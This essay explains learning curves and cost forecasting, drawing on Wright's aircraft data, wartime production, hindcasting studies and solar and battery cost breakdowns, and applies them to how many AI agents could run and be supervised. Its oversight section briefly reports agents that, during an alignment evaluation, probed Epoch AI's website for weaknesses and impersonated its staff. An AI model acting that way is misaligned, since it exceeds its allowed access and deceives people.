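# What technology learning curves imply for how fast capable AI agents could be deployed at scale

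## What a learning curve is and how it bears on the number of AI agents

A learning curve relates the cost of a product to the total number of units made so far. Each time that total doubles, the cost of one more unit falls by roughly the same percentage. Economists also call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law, after the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936. Computers, solar panels and batteries are the standard examples, and Our World in Data's *Learning curves* traces how each went from a niche product to a common one as it got cheaper.

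AI developers now sell AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. These agents can do part of an office employee's work. The price of running a model of a given ability is falling fast, and the stock of chips to run it on has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If both trends continue, how many agents could be running in a few years, and who could check their work?

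### The formula

The usual way to write a learning curve is

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply cost declines. Doubling Q multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whatever Q was before. The learning rate is the share of the cost that disappears with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the curve is a straight line, and analysts usually estimate b by fitting that line to past costs and past production.

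At a learning rate of 20% (a b of about 0.32), a unit's cost falls to 80% of its starting level after one doubling of cumulative production, 64% after two, and about 11% (0.8^10) after ten. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024, and the last of them requires producers to make as many units as they had made in the product's whole history until then. A young technology can therefore get cheaper quickly, while the cost of an old one on the same curve hardly falls.

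*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. After ten doublings of cumulative production, cost falls to 60% of its starting level at a 5% learning rate and to 0.6% at a 40% rate. Most minerals and fossil fuels have a learning exponent near zero, so decades of production have not made them cheaper.

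Even a small error in the learning rate compounds with each doubling. Our World in Data gives solar panels a learning rate of 20%, an average over several studies. It also reports that their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity doubled almost 21 times. A 20% rate would have brought the price down only to about $1. The two endpoints fit a rate of nearly 24%. (A footnote there derives 19.3% from the same figures, but it mistakenly uses the price change per doubling as the exponent b.) A difference of less than four percentage points in the learning rate therefore changes the final price by a factor of more than two and a half.

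Fitting a curve also requires a production history. Fusion power has almost none, and *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes fusion's learning curves as poorly constrained for lack of deployment data. AI has plenty of production but no obvious unit to count. Q could be chips made, text generated or models trained, and each choice gives a different number of doublings.

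### Learning curves and time trends

The main alternative is a time trend, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. Forecasters often call this a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled every two years. The formula is cost = a × (1 − r)^t, where a is now the starting cost, r is the yearly decline and t is the number of years.

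It is usually very hard to tell whether cost is falling with cumulative production or with time. Suppose the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by a steady 10.6% or so a year, and nobody could tell from the cost figures which of the two was responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on data for 51 products and technologies and found that they tend to forecast about equally well. For many of those products, cumulative production grew at a steady exponential rate, which makes the two formulas coincide.

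The learning curve and the time trend give different forecasts when the pace of deployment changes. If cumulative production doubles every year instead of every two, cost under the learning curve falls by 20% a year and reaches 11% of its starting level after ten years instead of twenty. Under the time trend, cost still falls by 10.6% a year, so the extra spending buys more units but no faster progress. If the market fills up and production growth slows, cost falls more slowly under the learning curve but at the same rate as before under the time trend.

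If agent costs follow a learning curve rather than a time trend, the date at which agents become cheap depends on spending decisions. A rush to install chips and run agents would lower the cost of later agents, which would open up new uses and lead to more production. This feedback rewards early, concentrated deployment. Way and colleagues found that when it is strong, an investor choosing between two technologies does better by putting most of the money into either one than by splitting it evenly, and a small change in the assumptions can switch the best choice from one technology to the other.

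It only operates if production itself lowers cost, and ordinary data are poor evidence of whether it does. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and the falling price raises sales enough that cumulative production doubles every two years. A fitted learning curve would give a learning rate of 19%, when the true rate is zero. Nordhaus's *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* shows that this confusion generally biases estimated learning rates upwards. Data from wartime arms production partly avoid the problem, because orders did not depend on falling prices.

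In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) favour learning curves but hold that experience does not directly cause costs to drop. They use experience because it is correlated with things that do lower costs, such as research and general effort, and is easier to measure. They add that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Whether AI belongs to the minority whose costs have fallen, and which formula to use, are empirical questions.

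### What it takes to run an agent

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. For each request, the chips first process all the input tokens together, then generate output tokens one at a time. For each new token, they must fetch from memory both the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and a stored record of the text so far. An agent makes many requests in a row, and the text keeps growing because it includes the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of earlier steps.

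Processing all that context reduces how much output chips can produce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many output tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate is 20 billion with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens (about the average for coding agents), and 500 million, or one fortieth as many, with 128,000.

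An estimate of the number of agents therefore needs three terms:

concurrent agents = computing power devoted to inference × efficiency of its use ÷ computing power one agent needs

A concurrent agent here is one continuously running session. This identity is true by definition, and the only dispute is about which inputs to use.

Figures for OpenAI from September 2025 show how the terms combine. Epoch AI estimated that the company had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used 44% of it, or some 480,000 H100-equivalents, for inference. It assumed that chips doing inference reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, so these could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

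Suppose one agent runs around the clock and writes 35 tokens per second, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. It would write 3 million tokens a day, which takes between 3 × 10^17 and 1.8 × 10^18 operations. Dividing the total operations available per day by that range gives between 5.5 million and 33 million concurrent agents. This probably overestimates the number of agents, because the calculation leaves out the work of reading input.

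Epoch AI used a different denominator, the number of tokens a person would get through in a working day, and arrived at about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that spread comes from the conversion between tokens and people. A day of human thought amounts to about 240,000 tokens based on the speed of thinking, but as many as 8 million based on what GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length. Counting sessions avoids this conversion but doesn't measure how much work gets done in a session.

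The terms also grow at different speeds. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects things that a count of arithmetic operations misses, such as memory and the links between chips. A projection of the number of agents based on arithmetic alone would have been too low by that factor.

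Learning curves describe what a unit costs its producer, while most public data on AI are posted prices, which include a profit margin. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 sold for $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sold for 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI kept half of its price as gross margin and that Kimi's developer sold close to cost. If so, the gap in cost was less than fourfold. Prices can also rise while costs fall, if demand exceeds what the available chips can supply, or fall without any learning, if competition reduces margins. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, but this is a trend in prices over time, not a learning rate.

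### Possible, affordable and supervisable agents

The identity gives the number of agents that hardware could run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) applied the same approach to the chips that manufacturers could build with memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. They estimated that these chips could run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using the most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a full-time employee, so in hours alone these agents would match 140 to 700 million full-time workers. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

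Buyers may pay for far fewer agents than the computing power could run. Li and Bye calculated that if only 20% of the computing power earned revenue at current prices, sales would still be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year. On those assumptions, customers would be paying for between a fifth and two fifths of the agents that the 20% could run. Price cuts would narrow the gap, since the same money would buy more hours of agent time.

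Other evidence suggests a shortage of chips rather than a glut of agents. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. But token counts combine cheap search summaries with expensive coding sessions, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix. Revenue seems a better guide to how many top-tier agents customers are paying for, though fivefold growth is unprecedented among companies of this size and may not last.

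Neither count depends on whether anyone can check what the agents do. Oversight capacity is the amount of agent activity that people and monitoring systems can check well enough to catch and correct serious errors. Dividing that capacity by the amount of checking each agent needs gives the number of agents that can be supervised. If, for illustration, every 100 hours of agent running time requires one hour of human review, an agent running all week needs 1.7 hours, and one person working 40 hours a week can cover about 24 agents. Reviewing 33 million agents would then take about 1.4 million people working full time, and reviewing 171 million would take about 7 million. If one hour in 1,000 is enough, both figures fall by a factor of ten. Monitoring software can do some of the checking, but if the monitor is itself an AI model, it draws on the same supply of chips as the agents.

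The right ratio depends on how often agents go wrong and in what way. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists two cases from November 2026. In one, Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The other, an incident report, describes agents that probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an outside company's alignment evaluation, though they reached no private data. Catching substandard analysis takes a reviewer who knows the subject and has time to read the work, while catching an agent that impersonates staff takes a person or system monitoring its actions as they happen.

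## Wartime aircraft and ships and whether production itself lowers cost

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* in 1936. He plotted the cost of an aircraft, and the components of that cost, against the aircraft's place in the production sequence. Labour per aircraft fell by 20% with each doubling of the number built. Benkard notes in *Learning and Forgetting* that materials and overhead per aircraft also fell.

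Wright's 20% reduction applied to the average labour per aircraft across all those built so far. Billon (1960), in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*, distinguishes this from a curve for each successive unit. On Wright's version, the first hundred aircraft take on average 23% as much labour as the first one, and the hundredth takes about 15%. The rule rested on little data. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of Wright's series ended before the 150th aircraft and the other before the 40th.

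Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Practice was only part of Wright's explanation. Workers became more proficient and were disrupted by fewer changes, but a longer run also spread machine setup time over more aircraft, and better tooling let a factory employ less skilled people. Mishina observes that Adam Smith gave nearly the same reasons for a pin factory's productivity, and Smith attributed them to the scale of production. A factory that has made a thousand aircraft usually also makes more per month than one that has made ten, so the effects of experience and scale are hard to separate.

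The Air Force and its suppliers later used the curve for planning and pricing, which raised the suspicion that it was self-fulfilling. If a contract assumes that hours will fall by 20% per doubling, managers may make sure they do. Billon examined 54 products from three manufacturers that did not plan by a curve. Labour hours still followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with a correlation above 0.90 in 50 of the 54 cases. But the slopes varied widely, even between models of one basic product from one firm, so nobody could have predicted a new product's slope before production began.

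### Why a falling curve does not settle the cause

A steady fall in cost as production grows does not show that production causes the fall. Lower prices also raise sales, and therefore production, and advances outside the industry, such as better machine tools, can cut costs at any volume. Fitting a learning curve means attributing both effects to cumulative production.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a simple model by Nordhaus to show how the error arises. Cost falls at a rate a for outside reasons, and it also falls with cumulative production, with a true learning exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d on its own, plus ε per cent for every 1% fall in price. If everything grows steadily, the exponent that an analyst would read off the graph is

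(a + b × d) ÷ (a × ε + d)

and this equals b only if a is zero.

Suppose outside progress lowers cost by 5% a year, the true learning rate is 10% (a b of 0.15), demand grows by 10% a year on its own, and the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1. The fitted exponent is then 0.43, a learning rate of 26%. A government that relied on this estimate and paid for an extra doubling of cumulative production would expect cost to fall by 26%, but it would fall by only 10%.

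In most industries, adding a time trend to the regression doesn't reliably show how much of the cost decline comes from experience and how much from the passage of time, because production grows at a fairly steady rate and experience rises in step with the calendar. Cumulative production is also a running total, which smooths out most of the fluctuations that could have separated the two effects. Small changes in how the regression is set up therefore produce very different answers.

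### The war as a natural experiment

American military orders in the Second World War come close to an experiment on whether production itself lowers cost, because battlefield needs drove them. A review board that the War Department appointed in August 1943 noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940, officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. The War Production Board's list of March 1942 had only three, with speed of delivery first and price left out.

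Military output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not grow at a constant rate. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The hours needed to build each car kept falling more or less continuously.

Price still mattered a little. The government could favour the cheaper of two similar planes, and an efficient supplier could hope for repeat orders. But manufacturers were working close to full capacity, so officials had little room to choose on price.

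Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime records. The most detailed has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or plants, most of them making aircraft. Another gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The broadest has ten price indices for War Department contracts, seven of which the researchers used in their main estimate. For each set, they estimated how much of the decline in cost was associated with growth in cumulative production and how much with the passage of time. The learning rates below are calculated from their exponents.

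| Wartime records | Learning rate after allowing for a time trend | Share of decline from the time trend | Share left for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of products | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% | 46% |

Fitting the labour hours without a time trend gives the same 20% that Wright found. In the published version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally.

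The evidence for an even split is much firmer for labour hours than for contract prices. When Lafond and colleagues let each series have its own time trend, the labour result held, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, with a margin of error wide enough to include the original estimate. The results also depend on guesses about prewar production. For aircraft in the unit-cost data, the researchers assumed one prewar unit for every five wartime ones. Other assumptions often give the time trend a larger share, though no plausible one raises it above about 70%.

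The time trend may be peculiar to the war. In the labour data it is more than 2% a month, far too fast for ordinary background progress. Some of it probably reflects new machinery and methods that reached many factories at once. Experience also did not lower prices everywhere, and those paid by the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, rose during the war. Industry had long made such goods in quantity, so even large wartime orders added few doublings of cumulative output.

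If experience and the passage of time each account for half of a product's cost decline, the effect of a deployment surge would be about midway between the learning curve and the time trend. In the earlier example, cost falls by 10.6% a year while cumulative production doubles every two years. If cumulative production starts to double every year, cost falls by about 15% a year under an even split. After ten years the product costs 19% of what it did at the start, compared with 11% under a pure learning curve and 33% under a pure time trend. If AI behaved like wartime munitions, a rush to deploy agents would make them cheaper sooner, but by less than a learning curve fitted to past prices would suggest.

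### Liberty ships and the price of new equipment

"Experience" in these estimates covers anything that accumulates with output, including research and new equipment. Economists have argued about what it includes since they began studying the Liberty ships, standardised cargo vessels that American yards built in the thousands. Billon cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that shipyard hours fell by 16% to 22% with each doubling of output. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in hours per Liberty ship to learning by workers and by the yards as organisations.

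Peter Thompson re-examined the case in 2001 with better data on the yards' capital. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson found that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that labour productivity had improved mostly because the yards had more equipment. Equipment and cumulative output had grown together, so without good data on equipment, its effect would be mistaken for the effect of practice. Thompson also attributed part of the gain to lower quality, since a worse ship can take fewer hours to build. Management seems to have mattered too, as a 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding found that rates of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard.

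Military orders do not remove this confusion, because they prompted the investment as well as the production of ships. Either way, demand led to fewer hours per ship. But the equipment also cost money, so the full cost of a ship fell by less than the hours did.

Labour hours for Boeing's B-17 bomber fell much faster than its price. At the company's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, labour per airframe fell by 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid per aircraft fell by only 40% between the first B-17E and the final B-17G, from $242,200 to $144,824, so a price forecast based on Boeing's labour hours would have been far too optimistic. The later aircraft was better, and Mishina notes that materials, rather than labour, made up most of an aircraft's total cost.

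A simple learning curve fits the B-17 plant's hours well and gives a learning rate of 28%. Once Mishina controlled for capital and other factors, the effect of cumulative output almost disappeared. Lafond and colleagues report that this finding did not hold in their much larger dataset. The B-17 case therefore gives good reason to distrust a learning rate taken from one factory, but less reason to doubt that experience lowers cost at all.

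### What firms forget when output falls

Boeing also lost some of its efficiency gains as it wound down the B-17 to make room for the larger B-29. Labour per B-17 airframe rose to 21,357 hours in December 1944, 39% above its low four months earlier. A learning curve cannot represent such a rise, because cumulative production never falls.

Benkard studied a longer reversal at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Military contracts usually give a producer a fairly smooth schedule, but Lockheed's output varied with the airline market, from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. Labour per aircraft followed a classic learning curve at first, falling to about one sixth of its initial level by the 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production. It then rose to a second peak at aircraft 181, completed in March 1980.

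Benkard considered several explanations for the peak in hours per aircraft, including a strike and idle workers kept on the payroll. The strike took place in late 1977, when Lockheed was building few aircraft anyway, and the peak came more than two years later. Idle workers would have made hours per aircraft peak when output was lowest, but the peak came when output had recovered.

Benkard's favoured explanation is organisational forgetting, in which a firm loses production experience over time. Lockheed's experience was mostly in its workforce. The company laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders returned. Its union contract made this worse by giving existing employees first claim on better jobs, so filling one opening could move as many as ten people into positions for which they needed retraining. Skills from the older models also carried over only in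 part to the shorter-fuselage version introduced in 1978.

If production had been steady, the data would not have revealed any forgetting. In Benkard's example, a 20% learning rate fits the data just as well as a 25% rate combined with 5% forgetting. The two give different forecasts as soon as output drops.

Researchers still dispute how much firms forget. Earlier studies had reported forgetting in the wartime shipyards too, but *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) used primary records and found much lower rates, possibly zero. How much a firm forgets may depend on where it keeps its knowledge. Benkard writes that learning in aircraft and ships comes mainly from workers repeating their tasks, while in semiconductors it comes mainly from engineers adjusting the process. AI looks closer to semiconductors. A trained model and the software that runs it survive a slump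 in sales, so a pause in deployment would probably not push costs back up the way a slump did at Lockheed.

### How fast wartime production grew

US defence spending increased almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Lafond and colleagues estimate that manufacturers built around 300,000 aircraft during the war, compared with about 60,000 in all the years before it.

Boeing's Plant No. 2 delivered 5 mass-produced B-17s in September 1941, 100 in July 1942, 200 in May 1943 and 362 in March 1944. Monthly output grew twentyfold in the first ten months, from a very low base, and 3.6-fold in the next twenty, or a little more than twofold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, without wartime mobilization. The comparison is loose because the AI figure counts installed capacity rather than monthly output and includes gains from better chips as well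 as more chips.

Boeing had a long head start. It entered the bomber's prototype in an army competition in 1935, the year Plant No. 2 opened, and built 134 aircraft of the early types before mass production began. The War Department ordered 512 of the new version in July 1940. The first deliveries took another fourteen months, while the company expanded its plant, tooling and workforce.

The government also took over much of the financial risk. For new products whose cost nobody knew, it paid the manufacturer's costs plus a fixed fee. It later renegotiated contracts based on actual costs, usually leaving a profit of between 5% and 13%. Contractors had little direct incentive to economise under these terms, but they could expand without knowing in advance what a unit would cost. Most American manufacturing firms took part in war production.

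Speed also depended on keeping the design fixed. Boeing froze the basic design with the B-17E, and later versions differed mainly in their armament. Ford blamed design changes for part of the delay in reaching full output at Willow Run, the plant it had built to make B-24 bombers. Lafond and colleagues say these fixed designs limit how far their results apply today, since many modern experience curves cover a succession of designs. That limit applies to AI, where developers keep replacing both the chips and the models that run on them.

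## Cost forecasts tested on dozens of technologies, from solar panels to nuclear reactors

Peacetime cost records cover a wider range of products than wartime ones, and they span repeated redesigns. Three studies used peacetime records to test how well past costs predict later ones. The studies share much of their data, mainly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and complex-systems researcher J. Doyne Farmer worked on all three. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

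All three rely on hindcasting. The researchers pick a past year, fit a formula to costs up to that year, forecast later costs and compare the forecast with what they actually were. This is a harder test than checking how well a formula fits the data, because a formula can fit old data closely and still forecast badly.

### Three tests

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), the earliest of the three, covered 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. Each had 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data. The researchers compared six formulas. Three were the learning curve, the time trend, and a learning curve with a one-year lag. A fourth, proposed by Goddard, made cost depend on annual rather than cumulative production, as it would if only economies of scale mattered. Nordhaus's formula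 combined the learning curve with a time trend, and one by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined cumulative with annual production.

The learning curve gave the best forecasts, followed closely by the time trend, which did slightly worse over long horizons. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons. Nordhaus's hybrid fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final ranking.

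Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how large an error to expect in cost forecasts. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They treated cost as a random walk with drift: each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. In an ordinary regression on time, cost is instead expected to return to the trend line, so a bad year has no effect on the next year's forecast.

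The researchers made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicted, once the researchers accounted for the way a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. At the longest horizons, real progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Lafond and colleagues' 2017 comparison used the same method on 51 of these 53 technologies and found the two formulas about equally accurate. When one formula was too optimistic about a product, the other usually was too. The learning curve's slight advantage is overstated, because the researchers gave it the actual production figures for the years they were forecasting, which a forecaster would have to guess in practice.

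### Why steady growth makes the two formulas coincide

Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two formulas perform so similarly. Suppose that annual production grows exponentially at a rate g and cost falls exponentially at a rate m:

production = q₀ × e^(gt)

cost = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Adding up all production until time t gives cumulative production, which grows at the same rate g:

Q = (q₀ ÷ g) × e^(gt)

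Solving this for time gives t = ln(gQ ÷ q₀) ÷ g. Putting that into the cost formula removes time altogether:

cost = c₀ × (gQ ÷ q₀)^(−m/g)

This is a learning curve with exponent b = m ÷ g. The derivation doesn't assume that production has any effect on cost.

In the solar data that Lafond and colleagues used, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and cost fell at a rate of 0.121. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.38, which matches the exponent they measured directly and corresponds to a learning rate of 23%.

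A mixture of the two formulas fits just as well, as long as the learning exponent times g, plus the rate of the time trend, equals m. For solar panels, the same history is consistent with a learning rate of 23% and no time trend, a learning rate of 12% and a time trend of 5.9% a year, or no learning and a time trend of 11.4% a year. If production growth then halved, cost would fall by 5.9% a year in the first case, 8.7% in the second and 11.4% in the third.

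Growth in cumulative production fluctuates less than growth in annual production. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula in which the variance of the first equals the variance of the second times tanh(g ÷ 2), where g is the average growth rate. If annual production grows by 10% a year on average and typically strays from that by ten percentage points, growth in cumulative production strays by only about two. Nagy and colleagues concluded that their database didn't contain enough interrupted or accelerating production histories to tell the formulas apart, which is why the wartime records are so valuable.

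Because a fitted exponent is a ratio of two growth rates, it can be large for a product whose cost is falling slowly. In the same dataset, the cost of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, fell by about 4% a year while cumulative production grew by only 2.3% a year. The fitted learning rate is 69%, three times that of solar panels. At that pace cumulative production takes 30 years to double, but the data cover only nine years, so nobody has observed the doubling that is predicted to cut the cost by 69%.

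A recent forecast for space launches may have the same weakness. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. If cumulative payload also grows at that rate, it will double fewer than three times by then, and cost would have to fall by roughly 60% with each doubling. Learning rates usually range from 5% to 40%. The study uses 13.3% because that was the average since 2010, around when the pace of improvement picked up.

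### How fast forecasts go wrong

In its simplest form, the error formula that Farmer and Lafond tested is

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The error is measured in the natural logarithm of cost, K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and τ is the number of years ahead. The letter m now stands for the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, which is one fewer than the number of years of data.

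The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true trend. The second comes from misestimating the trend. An average over m yearly changes is typically off by K ÷ √m, and that error is added again for each year of the forecast. The second term is larger whenever τ exceeds m, so when a forecast covers more years than the data behind it, most of its error comes from misestimating the trend.

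With short records, K must also be estimated from only a few numbers. Allowing for this replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which gives much wider ranges for small samples. It also multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3). With four years of data, m is 3 and the expected squared error is infinite.

Farmer and Lafond estimated that the price of solar panels falls by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. If a product with these values has a price of 100 today, the central forecast for five years from now is 61. The table gives the 95% range around that forecast, assuming that each record shows exactly these values and that the yearly shocks are independent.

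| Years of price data | Margin of error, as a factor either way | Range for the price in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,900 | 0.02 to 176,000 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 6 to 640 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12 to 301 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 16 to 226 |
| 34 | 2.1 | 29 to 126 |

Three years of annual prices are therefore too few to make a forecast, and a forecast based on five years can't rule out that the price will triple. These ranges are also too narrow, because squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. The errors were larger because a real shock tends to be followed by another in the same direction.

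The estimated trend depends only on the first and last prices in the record, so monthly prices over the same three years give no better estimate of it than annual ones, though they do give a better estimate of K.

Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K, the volatility of yearly cost changes, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate of decline. For a product whose price halves every year, K is about 0.55. With five years of annual data, the 95% range for the price three years ahead extends a factor of 54 above and below the forecast. Quarterly prices would narrow that to a factor of about 14, but the range would still run from less than 1% of today's price to almost double it.

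DNA sequencing had the fastest decline in the dataset, at about 57% a year. Epoch AI reports that AI prices fall 47% a quarter, which compounds to 92% a year, faster than any decline on which anyone has tested these formulas. AI prices have fallen very fast, but a record of a few years is poor evidence of how fast they will fall over the next five.

Longer records made the forecasts more accurate. When Farmer and Lafond raised the number of yearly changes behind each forecast from 4 to 16, errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology had a constant underlying trend. Some technologies' trends did change suddenly, but not by enough or often enough to spoil the forecasts overall. Using 33 yearly changes for solar panels, the researchers estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

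### What made solar panels and batteries cheaper

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to $0.82. Estimates of the learning rate vary, mainly because studies use different data, places and periods and measure experience differently, according to Lafond and colleagues.

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) studied why solar panel costs fell. They modelled the cost of a panel as the sum of silicon, other materials, and expenses such as labour, electricity and depreciation that fall per panel as the factory gets larger. Dividing by the panel's power output gave a cost per watt of $29.07 in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

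They then calculated how much of each fall came from each variable. The changes multiply, so the effect of one depends on the others. For example, using half as much silicon saves fewer dollars if silicon has already become cheap. Their method weights the proportional change in each variable by a kind of average of the costs it affects over the period, so that the contributions add up to the total.

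| Cause of the fall in cost per watt | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer defective products | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency, silicon use and wafer size to research and development. Those three gains account for half of the cost decline before 2001. After 2001, economies of scale became almost as important as research. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. Practice on the production line mattered much less, and they credit it mainly with the fall in defects, which contributed 7%.

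Market growth still contributed a great deal, because sales paid for larger factories and companies' own research. If AI follows the solar pattern, deployment will lower costs mainly through the investment it attracts, and much less through practice at running agents.

The percentages depend heavily on the cost formula. Nemet's earlier study attributed 46% of the cost decline in 1980–2001 to factory size, against 8% in Kavlak and colleagues' study. Nemet assumed that all costs fall with factory size, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials. They found their results robust to uncertainty in the inputs, but a different formula can change the ranking.

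Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the whole approach overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. A breakdown by cause can correctly identify where the savings came from without showing that anyone could have planned them. If Green is right, the solar learning rate partly reflects good luck, and other technologies with similar support might not match it.

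Lithium-ion battery prices have dropped by about 97% since the first commercial cells in 1991, a rate that MIT News describes as similar to that of solar panels. In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the same kind of breakdown to a standard cylindrical cell and estimated that its cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour of storage in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s.

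The largest share of the decline, 38%, came from packing more charge into the same cell. Cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode) contributed 18%. Lower factory costs contributed 14%, although the data are poor and the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Ziegler and colleagues attribute most of the total decline to research and development, above all in chemistry and materials science, and the next largest part to economies of scale. They suggest batteries improved so quickly partly because chemists could try many combinations of electrode and electrolyte.

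The measured pace also depends on what counts as one unit. Cost per kilowatt-hour leaves out the value of a lighter or smaller battery. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020) estimated considerably faster improvement when it counted energy density as part of what a battery provides. Price per token similarly leaves out how good the tokens are.

### Why nuclear reactors did not get cheaper

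Nuclear power is about as old as solar power. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. The cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants then generally rose by a factor of two or three, and Farmer and Lafond report that nuclear costs have tended to rise worldwide. In 2015 the agreed price for power from Hinkley Point, a planned British nuclear plant, was about $0.14 per kilowatt-hour, while a solar project in Dubai had won a contract at $0.06. These prices are hard to compare directly because solar power is intermittent and nuclear plants have waste and insurance costs.

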